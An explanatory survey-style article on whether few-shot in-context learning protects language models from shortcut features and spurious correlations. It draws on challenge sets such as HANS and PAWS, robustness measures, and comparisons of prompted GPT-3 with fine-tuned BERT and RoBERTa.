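# In-context learning and shortcut features: does learning from a few examples resist spurious correlations?

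## Shortcuts, and two ways to teach a language model a task

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict words. Users can adapt it to a particular task, such as sorting reviews into good and bad, in two ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model continues the pattern. In both cases, the examples may fit more than one rule, and the model may follow one the user did not intend. Some researchers have argued that in-context learning reduces this risk, because a model given only a handful of examples has little chance to pick up their accidental patterns.

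Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, illustrate the problem with reviews. Suppose a prompt contains several positive film reviews, each labelled 1, and several negative restaurant reviews, each labelled 0. The user may want the label to track sentiment (1 for positive, 0 for negative) or topic (1 for films, 0 for restaurants), and both rules fit every example. Testing the model on another positive film review wouldn't reveal which rule it follows, since the label is 1 under both. A positive restaurant review would, because its label is 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the topic rule. Each labelled example in the prompt is a demonstration, and demonstrations are underspecified when two or more rules explain them equally well. A model's tendency to follow one feature over the other in such a case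 is its feature bias.

### Shortcuts and intended features

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than chance when stars and moons appeared in other places, so it had learned location.

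The intended feature is the property of the input that the person setting the task wants the answer to depend on, here shape. A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that uses some other feature, gives right answers on the usual data, and fails when that feature no longer predicts the intended one. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the task, such as the link between stars and the top right corner. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

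Ordinary testing does not separate a shortcut from the intended rule. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so the same correlations appear in both. A rule that merely memorizes the training items will fail such a test, but all three star-and-moon rules pass it. To tell them apart, researchers need test items that differ systematically from the training data. They also need to decide what the task is, which Geirhos and colleagues say depends on the observer. For example, if a user wanted the reviews sorted by topic, sentiment would be the shortcut.

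In language, however, many of the features that shortcuts exploit do bear on the answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Replacing Spielberg with someone else doesn't change the review's sentiment, but removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. They describe the difference using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, given an input that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, given an input that has neither. The director's name scores low on both measures. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency for the label "contradiction", as does word overlap between two sentences for the label "entailment".

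A competent reader also uses word overlap; the mistake is to rely on it alone. To test for reliance on an irrelevant feature, a tester can change the feature and check that the answer stays the same. Changing a necessary feature should change the answer, so the tester instead needs items that share the feature but have different correct labels.

### How fine-tuning and in-context learning work

Both methods start with pretraining, a long initial training on general text. The model receives text with some words hidden and assigns a probability to each word that could fill the gap. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the original word more probable. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from a corpus of more than three billion words to fill in masked words within a passage and to judge whether one sentence followed another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned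 to predict the next word.

To fine-tune BERT, researchers add a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of an input into a score for each label. For each labelled example, the training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and shifts the weights slightly to lower it. Training often covers hundreds of thousands of examples and goes through them more than once. Because the loss depends only on the model's answers, the model can learn to rely on a crude cue that gives the right answer on nearly all the training examples. The few examples that contradict the cue have little effect on the weights. Du, He and colleagues (2022) report in their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, that models tend to learn such easy features early in fine-tuning. They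 trace shortcuts to skewed data, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure.

In-context learning involves no loss and no adjustment. In the basic form that Si, Friedman and colleagues describe, the experimenter first chooses a template, for instance the word "Input:" followed by the review and then the word "Label:". Next comes a choice of label words, which can be as bare as "1" and "0". The prompt strings together all the demonstrations in this format, sixteen of them in their experiments, and ends with the test review and a last "Label:" with nothing after it. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The experimenter looks up the probabilities of the two label words and takes the larger as the model's answer:

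f(x) = argmax over y of p( v(y) | c(D, x) )

Here D is the set of demonstrations, x is the test input, c(D, x) is the finished prompt, and v(y) is the word that stands for label y. If the model assigns "1" a probability of 0.30 and "0" a probability of 0.12, the answer is 1, and the remaining 0.58, spread over other words, is ignored. Few-shot prompting uses a handful of demonstrations, while zero-shot prompting uses none and usually gives an instruction instead.

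Sixteen reviews are too few to teach a network what praise looks like, so that ability has to come from pretraining. The demonstrations at most indicate which of the model's abilities the user wants. A prompted model's shortcuts can therefore come from two sources. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call a shortcut "acquired" when the model picks it up from a regularity in the demonstrations, and "instinctive" when it comes from earlier training, such as a standing preference for certain label words. They add that instinctive shortcuts may make acquired ones more likely. The argument from few examples applies directly only to acquired shortcuts.

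### Natural language inference and its artifacts

Many experiments on shortcuts use natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely not true, and "neutral" if it might be true. The early work mostly uses two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI (also written MultiNLI). SNLI is built on photo captions, while MNLI draws on several genres and has about 393,000 training pairs.

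Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both. Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each label, and the workers found quick ways to do it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) describe a premise about a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailed sentence drops the detail and keeps only that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral one adds a purpose, that the woman is providing for her family, and the contradiction adds a "not". Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns these habits leave across a dataset annotation artifacts. Words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are signs of contradiction. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. Some SNLI workers seem to have made entailed sentences by deleting words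 from the premise, since 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2 percent of the others. Some habits may come from the official guidelines, where the sample answer changed two dogs in a field to "animals outdoors".

To measure how much these traces reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without a premise, and always choosing the most common label gives 34 to 35 percent accuracy, but the classifier got 67 percent right on SNLI and 52 to 54 percent on MNLI. They then tested three inference models that were strong at the time and read both sentences. On SNLI, the best of these scored 93.4 percent on the items the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7 percent on the items it had got wrong. The difference may partly reflect the second group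 being harder in other respects. Still, 72.7 percent is far above what the artifacts alone would give, so these models had learned something of the task as well as the artifacts.

### Two challenge sets: HANS and PAWS

A challenge set is a set of test items built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer on many of them. The standard one for natural language inference is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced. It targets the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. In a typical item, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it.

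HANS covers three versions of the assumption, each narrower than the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, as in the doctor and the actor.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

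McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each version, five in which the hypothesis follows from the premise and five in which it does not, and generated 1,000 items from each template. Half of the 30,000 items are labeled entailment and half non-entailment, a label that merges "neutral" and "contradiction". In every item, all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

The MNLI training data favors the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation without giving up the overlap rule. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, reached 84 percent accuracy on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it correctly labelled nearly all the entailment items but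 only 4 to 16 percent of the non-entailment items, depending on the version of the rule. It labelled none correctly when the two sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

BERT's architecture can handle HANS given suitable training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, built on the same templates but with no item from the test, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 percent on both labels. When they held some templates back, BERT handled several of the unseen sentence types well and others not at all. People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent on HANS, but their errors were split almost evenly between the two labels (75 percent correct on entailment, 77 on non-entailment). Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

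PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) does the same for a related task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Models for this task are usually trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Few of its non-paraphrases share many words, and of the roughly 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words, only 20 percent differ in meaning. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) created more pairs that share many words but differ in meaning. They used a program to swap words within a sentence and kept the results that a language model rated as fluent. Human raters then corrected the sentences and judged whether each pair had the same meaning. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5 percent on QQP and 33.5 percent on the Quora part of PAWS.

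Only 31.3 percent of the pairs in the Quora part are paraphrases, so 50 percent is the wrong baseline for the second figure. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31 percent, close to BERT's score, while one that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69 percent. As with HANS, suitable training data helped. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the fine-tuning data, BERT reached 85 percent on PAWS and kept its 90.5 percent on QQP.

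### Three measures of robustness

The simplest measure is challenge-set accuracy, the share of challenge items that a model gets right. This partly reflects general ability, since a model that is better at the task overall will usually do better on the challenge set too. Many studies therefore report a robustness gap, which is accuracy on ordinary test items minus accuracy on the challenge set. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) compute this gap in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, using MNLI for the ordinary items and HANS for the challenge set.

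A small gap sounds like good news, but a model can get one by doing poorly on the ordinary items. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Challenge accuracy | Robustness gap | Challenge accuracy expected from the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 74 | 4 | 68 | +6 |
| Model B | 90 | 79 | 11 | 80 | −1 |

Model A has a much smaller gap, but Model B answers more of the challenge items correctly, so someone choosing a model for difficult inputs should pick B. Random guessing is a more extreme example. A model that picked at random among MNLI's three labels would score about 33 percent on MNLI and 50 percent on HANS, which treats two of the labels as one, for a gap of about minus 17 points.

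The last two columns show effective robustness, which compares a model with others that do equally well on ordinary data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 image classifiers. They found that a classifier's accuracy on the standard test set predicted its accuracy on a newly collected one almost perfectly. That gives a baseline, β(x), the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond it:

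ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. To obtain β, one plots many standard models, puts both accuracies on a log-odds scale, log(a / (1 − a)), and fits a straight line. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. The control matters for language too: Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluated more than 350 models and found that in many cases ordinary accuracy alone determined accuracy on shifted data.

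Taori and colleagues point out that a change to a model can raise its effective robustness, ρ, while lowering both accuracies, so a higher ρ doesn't always mean a better model. The measure also depends on which models are used to fit the trend line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate lines for classifiers trained on two different image datasets. A BERT fine-tuned on MNLI and a GPT-3 prompted with sixteen MNLI pairs differ at least as much in what they learned from, so one line may not suit both.

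### Reading a HANS score by label

None of these measures works well on HANS when averaged over the two labels. A model that always answers "entailment" gets half the items right, the same score expected from random guessing. BERT's 2019 results average about 55 percent, which makes it look slightly better than chance. The table shows those results, in percent, next to those that Si, Gan and colleagues reported in 2022 for a GPT-3 model with sixteen MNLI demonstrations in the prompt.

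| Version of the overlap rule | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | GPT-3, entailment | GPT-3, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 | 87.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-3's overall score was 75.3 percent, but its results varied by type of item. It showed no sign of the shortcut on the lexical overlap items, where it did better on non-entailment, but on the constituent items it scored below chance when the rule gave the wrong answer. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar overall score, 77.1 percent, for fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT with more pretraining data. Joshi and colleagues split RoBERTa-large's results by label and found 99.9 percent on entailment and 56.2 percent on non-entailment.

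Even the non-entailment score does not measure the shortcut alone. HANS uses many constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably", and a model may fail on these because its training data contained few examples of them. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI items in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On the non-entailment items among these, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6 percent and BERT scored 82.5 percent, compared with BERT's 12.9 percent on the HANS items in their tests. The failure rate on HANS is therefore a poor guide to how often the shortcut would cause errors on everyday text. But unfamiliar grammar cannot fully explain the failures, because it would lower accuracy on both labels. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT was right on every passive sentence that entailed its hypothesis and wrong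 on every one that did not.

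## The argument that few examples protect against shortcuts

### The claim in the GPT-3 paper

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and gave three reasons for wanting a model that can perform a new task without a large labelled dataset. First, collecting such a dataset for every task is often impractical. Second, people rarely need one, since a short instruction or a couple of examples is usually enough. Third, the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with the expressiveness of the model, roughly the range of rules it can represent, and with "the narrowness of the training distribution". Fine-tuning combines the two, because developers make a model large so that it can absorb a lot of general text, then train it on one narrow dataset. Brown and colleagues cite the HANS results and annotation artifacts as evidence that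 a high benchmark score may overstate what a fine-tuned model can do.

Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100, because its context window, the most text it could receive at once, was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). They list a lower risk of learning an overly narrow distribution as an advantage of few-shot prompting. They also suggest that the model may avoid spurious correlations in zero-shot prompting, "unless they occur very broadly across the large corpus of pre-training data". They did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their paper has no comparison that would test these claims.

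Written out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Models learn shortcuts through exposure to task data.
2. A prompt exposes a model to very little task data.
3. Broad pretraining does not give a model the same shortcuts.
4. So a prompted model relies on shortcuts less than a fine-tuned one does.

### Shortcuts learned from task data

Testing the same model before and after it receives any task data can show whether the data teach a shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. RoBERTa fills in masked words instead of continuing a text, so they put a masked word between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "Yes" (entailment), "Maybe" (neutral) and "No" (contradiction). This gives a zero-shot classifier, with no training on the task. They then fine-tuned the model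 in the same format on 16 to 512 examples per label, drawing five random samples at each size. They also tried fine-tuning with a penalty on large changes to the weights.

| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, 512 per label | Fine-tuned with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS (challenge set for MNLI) | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS (challenge set for QQP) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
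| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test (challenge set for SNLI) | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of actual paraphrases that the model finds. The other figures are accuracies. The Scramble Test uses pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the nouns swapped.

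Fine-tuning raised the ordinary scores by 33 points or more and lowered the score on every challenge set. The change was sharpest on the lexical overlap items of HANS, where median accuracy fell below 10 percent when the premise did not entail the hypothesis and reached 100 percent when it did. Utama and colleagues saw scores move in the same directions in RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT, and with three other prompt templates.

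The model can have learned the strict form of the overlap rule from only a few of its training pairs. At the rates that McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI, a random sample of 1,536 pairs (512 for each of three labels) would contain about eight that support the rule and one that contradicts it. The model probably also learned from the many pairs in which the two sentences share most but not all of their words.

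More examples also mean more training steps, so Utama and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained on 32 examples per label for up to 50 passes, and accuracy on the non-entailment items of HANS dropped early and then levelled off. For the same number of steps, the model did better on HANS after many passes over 32 examples per label than after one pass over 512. Adding different examples seems to do more harm than training for longer, as the argument requires. Du and colleagues cite work in which longer fine-tuning improved generalization.

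The penalty adds a second term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning, θᵢ* is its value after pretraining, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α shifts the emphasis toward the ordinary loss as training goes on. On HANS, this method recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points that plain fine-tuning had lost, but it lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. Some of the model's resistance to the overlap rule must therefore have been in the pretrained weights, and plain fine-tuning overwrote it.

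The zero-shot model, however, got only half of MNLI right, so its robustness gap of minus 11.5 points reflects its weakness on ordinary items more than its strength on HANS. Utama and colleagues also combined "neutral" and "contradiction" into one "non-entailment" label by adding their probabilities, so a model that gave each of the three original labels a third would always answer "non-entailment". Such indecision could have raised the zero-shot score on non-entailment items, but it can't explain the overall score of 62.6 percent, because always answering "non-entailment" would score 50.

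Newer work also finds that fine-tuning can teach a shortcut, but doesn't always. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning ambiance was positive and every other review was negative. A model fine-tuned on 4,038 of these reviews learned to predict a positive label when "ambiance" appeared. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared 10 percent and 90 percent degrees of spurious correlation in the training data, using three training methods on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. The models often did worse at the higher level, but not always.

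### Comparisons at equal ordinary accuracy

Utama and colleagues compared models that were 33 points apart on MNLI. Someone choosing between prompting and fine-tuning would also want to know whether seeing fewer examples helps among models that do equally well on ordinary data, which is what effective robustness measures.

Limiting training on a dataset does seem to help image classifiers resist its shortcuts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions and can classify a picture given only the names of the classes. Much like Brown and colleagues, they reason that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit patterns specific to a dataset it never trained on. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and several shifted versions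 of it, zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75 percent. When Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's internal features using the ImageNet training set, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Zero-shot CLIP was also more robust than a classifier trained on just 16 pictures per class, although the two were equally accurate on ImageNet.

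*From What to How* (2025), a later study of CLIP, reports that classifying images from class names resists spurious correlations better than training classifiers on CLIP's features, but does much worse when a name is ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine) or when the picture contains writing. Without task examples, the model has less information about what the user means.

Radford and colleagues wondered whether their result would hold for language models such as GPT. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this on 14 datasets covering natural language inference, sentiment analysis and question answering. They hypothesized that a more sample-efficient model, which needs fewer labelled examples to reach the same ordinary accuracy, would pick up fewer of the dataset's quirks. For instance, if the word "cat" never appears in a model's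 SNLI training examples, the model can't learn from them that "cat" is a sign of contradiction in that dataset.

Since two models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, Liu and colleagues trained each one on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results. They could then read off, for any level of ordinary accuracy, how many examples a model needed and how well it did on shifted data. They tried three ways of making models more sample-efficient:

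| Change | Effect on examples needed | Effect on average robustness at equal ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in a prompt format | Fewer, when training data are scarce | Better, when training data are scarce |
| Larger model | Fewer on all three tasks | Better for sentiment, about the same for inference and question answering |
| More pretraining data | Fewer on all three tasks | Better for inference and sentiment, about the same for question answering |

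The benefit of the prompt format disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Even with fewer examples, the format did not help a model trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. Zero-shot prediction, which uses no task examples, fell on or below the trend line for models fine-tuned in the prompt format. Those models were therefore at least as robust, given their ordinary accuracy, even though they had seen labelled task data. If robustness depended only on exposure to task examples, zero-shot prediction should have been the most robust.

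These results are compatible with those of Utama and colleagues. HANS isolates one shortcut, so a model that doesn't rely on that shortcut will score higher. The datasets Liu and colleagues tested on differ from the training data in many ways, and avoiding the training set's quirks helps with only some of them. When they trained models on SST-2, which consists of single sentences, and tested them on IMDb, which consists of whole reviews, larger models were less robust than smaller ones. They attributed this to input length, since larger models did better on short inputs but no better on long ones.

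The other half of the GPT-3 claim is that the risk grows with the expressiveness of the model. If size roughly measures expressiveness, larger models should have been less robust, but on average they were equally or more robust. Du and colleagues also report that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa generalized better than the smaller ones. Brown and colleagues had cited only a finding that larger models do not necessarily generalize better, which is weaker than their own claim.

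Neither Utama and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested in-context learning with demonstrations. Liu and colleagues name this as a gap in their study, and Mosbach and colleagues compared in-context learning directly with fine-tuning in 2023. The two earlier studies support the claims that fine-tuning on task data can teach a model a shortcut, and that using less of that data makes the model more robust on some tasks but not others.

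### What a short prompt can teach and rule out

GPT-3's context window forced its prompts to be short. Later models accept much longer prompts, and *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) lists studies that use hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, including some that put a whole dataset in the prompt. Using only a few examples is now a choice, with an advantage and a drawback.

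The advantage is that a short prompt can't reveal weak correlations. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that a word such as "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, but that the people collecting the data throw out a negative review containing it with probability r and draw another. Among the reviews that contain the word, the share of positive ones becomes

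p = 1 / (2 − r)

If they throw out one in five, p is 55.6 percent. Collecting more data in the same way leaves p at 55.6 percent and makes the link easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues propose a statistical test for such links and apply it to SNLI with a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. With two labels and the same correction, a link of 55.6 percent would typically pass the test only once the word had appeared about 2,000 times. A word that appeared in sixteen examples, all with the same label, would not pass.

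Fine-tuned models pick up correlations of this kind. Gardner and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on SNLI and gave it inputs with a single word and no second sentence. The predicted probability of entailment was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for words strongly correlated with entailment than for words weakly correlated with it. A prompt of sixteen examples contains almost no information about most of these correlations, so the argument from few examples is right here.

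But a short prompt does little to rule out spurious features. If a coin toss decided whether each of a million features was present in each example, regardless of the label, each feature would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching all n labels. With 16 examples, about 15 of the million would match every label by chance. A million features is plausible for text, since 1,000 words form about 500,000 pairs, but real features are neither independent nor equally common.

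A feature with a real but imperfect link to the label is harder to rule out. If it agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, the chance that n examples include no counterexample is 0.9ⁿ. The table shows both calculations, plus one for a feature that agrees 99 percent of the time.

| Examples | Coin-flip features, out of a million, that match every label | Chance of no counterexample, 90% feature | Chance of no counterexample, 99% feature |
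|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62,500 | 65.6% | 96.1% |
| 16 | 15 | 18.5% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 3.4% | 72.5% |
| 100 | practically none | 0.003% | 36.6% |

So the 90 percent feature would look like a perfect rule in nearly one in five prompts with 16 examples, but in about one in 38,000 prompts with 100 examples.

Statisticians meet the first of these problems wherever features far outnumber examples. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, describe gene activity data with 47,292 measurements for each of 90 people. A standard procedure selected 25 of these measurements to predict the activity of one further gene, and the fit had a correlation of 0.92. With so many candidates, however, even unrelated measurements can fit well. Fan and colleagues worked out how high the best correlation would be by chance, so that researchers can compare their own result with it.

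By the counts of McCoy and colleagues, the overlap rule in natural language inference gives the right answer for 89 percent of the MNLI pairs it applies to, which is close to the 90 percent case. But it applies to only about 0.6 percent of all pairs, so the chance of meeting a counterexample is much smaller than in the table. About 91 percent of random sixteen-pair prompts would contain no pair the rule applies to, and about 99 percent would contain none that contradicts it. A random prompt of this size therefore gives a model hardly any opportunity to learn the strict rule, or to unlearn it if the model already follows it.

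More examples help only if the candidate rules give different answers on some of them. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 training examples in which the model receives two numbers and has to produce a third. The answer was always two more than the first number and two less than the second, so both rules fitted every example. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on pairs for which the two rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, for example, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the rule about the first number in 65.3 percent of tests and the rule about the second in 34.7 percent. Another thousand examples built the same way would also have fitted both rules.

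### What pretraining has to supply

When several rules fit all the examples, which one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever besides the examples makes it favor one rule over another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the general point that data are always consistent with many solutions, and that pretraining can give a network quite different inductive biases from those of an untrained one. A model with a strong bias toward sentiment over topic would infer the right rule from very few ambiguous labelled reviews, but a model with the opposite bias would infer the wrong rule, and there would be too few examples to correct the error.

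Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much generalization after fine-tuning can depend on the representations a model learned in pretraining. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each running from one city to another. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each test example mixed cities from both groups.

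All the models had the same kind of pretraining data and the same fine-tuning task, and their final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another. But their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Accuracy on held-out examples of the familiar kind was a poor predictor of failure on the mixed test. The median accuracy on these familiar examples was 89 percent, and models that failed the mixed test often did as well on them as models that passed. Changing the order of the fine-tuning data usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining run.

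To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate the internal representations of one of the best, using only pretraining text. They then fine-tuned the two models while still training them to match those representations, and accuracy on the mixed test was 27 and 28 percent. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7 percent. The models that generalized best also tended to have weights that changed least during fine-tuning, which is consistent with Utama and colleagues' finding that penalizing such changes helped. The networks were small and the task was artificial, and Yang and Park fine-tuned the models instead of prompting them. A prompted model depends on its pretraining even more directly, because prompting does not change its weights.

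The argument from few examples therefore depends mainly on the premise that broad pretraining does not teach the same shortcuts. Task data can teach shortcuts, and a short prompt contains little of it, so the prompt is unlikely to add many new ones. But this does not settle which rule the model had already learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether few-shot prompting teaches GPT-3 a task or helps it recognize one from pretraining. The more it recognizes tasks rather than learning them from the prompt, the more its rules for them also come from pretraining.

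Broad training data may reduce the influence of any one dataset's quirks without making the model better at handling unfamiliar input. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP got 88 percent right on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits unlike almost anything in CLIP's pretraining data, and that a simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. They conclude that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalization and instead relies on pretraining data varied enough that most test images will resemble something in it.

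Pretraining can leave a language model with shortcuts before it sees any examples in a prompt, and GPT-3's results on HANS may be a case of this. With sixteen MNLI demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 scored below chance on the constituent items that contradict the overlap rule. Sixteen random MNLI pairs would seldom include even one whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, so if GPT-3 was following the overlap rule on those items, it most likely learned the rule in pretraining.

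## Prompted and fine-tuned models compared

### GPT-3 against BERT and RoBERTa

In 2022, Si and colleagues compared GPT-3 with smaller fine-tuned models on five robustness tests, including HANS, and concluded that prompting GPT-3 was more robust in all of them. They used the code-davinci-002 version of GPT-3. For HANS and PAWS, they prompted it with sixteen demonstrations drawn at random from MNLI or QQP, while BERT and RoBERTa were fully fine-tuned on the same datasets.

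| | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Robustness gap | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |
| Robustness gap | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

The gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy is 9.7 points smaller for GPT-3 than for RoBERTa, but only because GPT-3 did worse on the ordinary items in MNLI. It scored 11.5 points lower than RoBERTa on MNLI and 1.8 points lower on HANS.

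The results by label are slightly more favorable to GPT-3. Compared with Joshi and colleagues' figures for RoBERTa-large, GPT-3 scored on average about 8 points higher where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer and about 14 points lower where it gives the right one. A model could produce the same pattern just by answering "entailment" less often, so this is weak evidence that GPT-3 relied less on overlap.

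The PAWS result is much stronger. GPT-3 scored 34.2 points higher than RoBERTa on PAWS, the challenge set, and only 5.5 points lower on QQP, so its smaller gap between the two comes mostly from better accuracy on PAWS. GPT-3 was clearly less likely to call two sentences paraphrases just because they shared the same words. But its PAWS score is only a few points above the roughly 70 percent it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase", so the result doesn't establish whether GPT-3 could tell which of these pairs meant the same thing.

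The other three tests did not target a particular shortcut. One used MRQA, a collection of reading comprehension datasets, with six for training and six others for testing. Its results are F1 scores, which here measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. In the contrast set, experts had changed the correct answers to yes-or-no questions by making small edits to the questions or their passages. AdvGLUE contains inputs altered by automated attacks to cause mistakes and then checked by people.

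| Test | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, shifted | GPT-3, ordinary | GPT-3, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Contrast set | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
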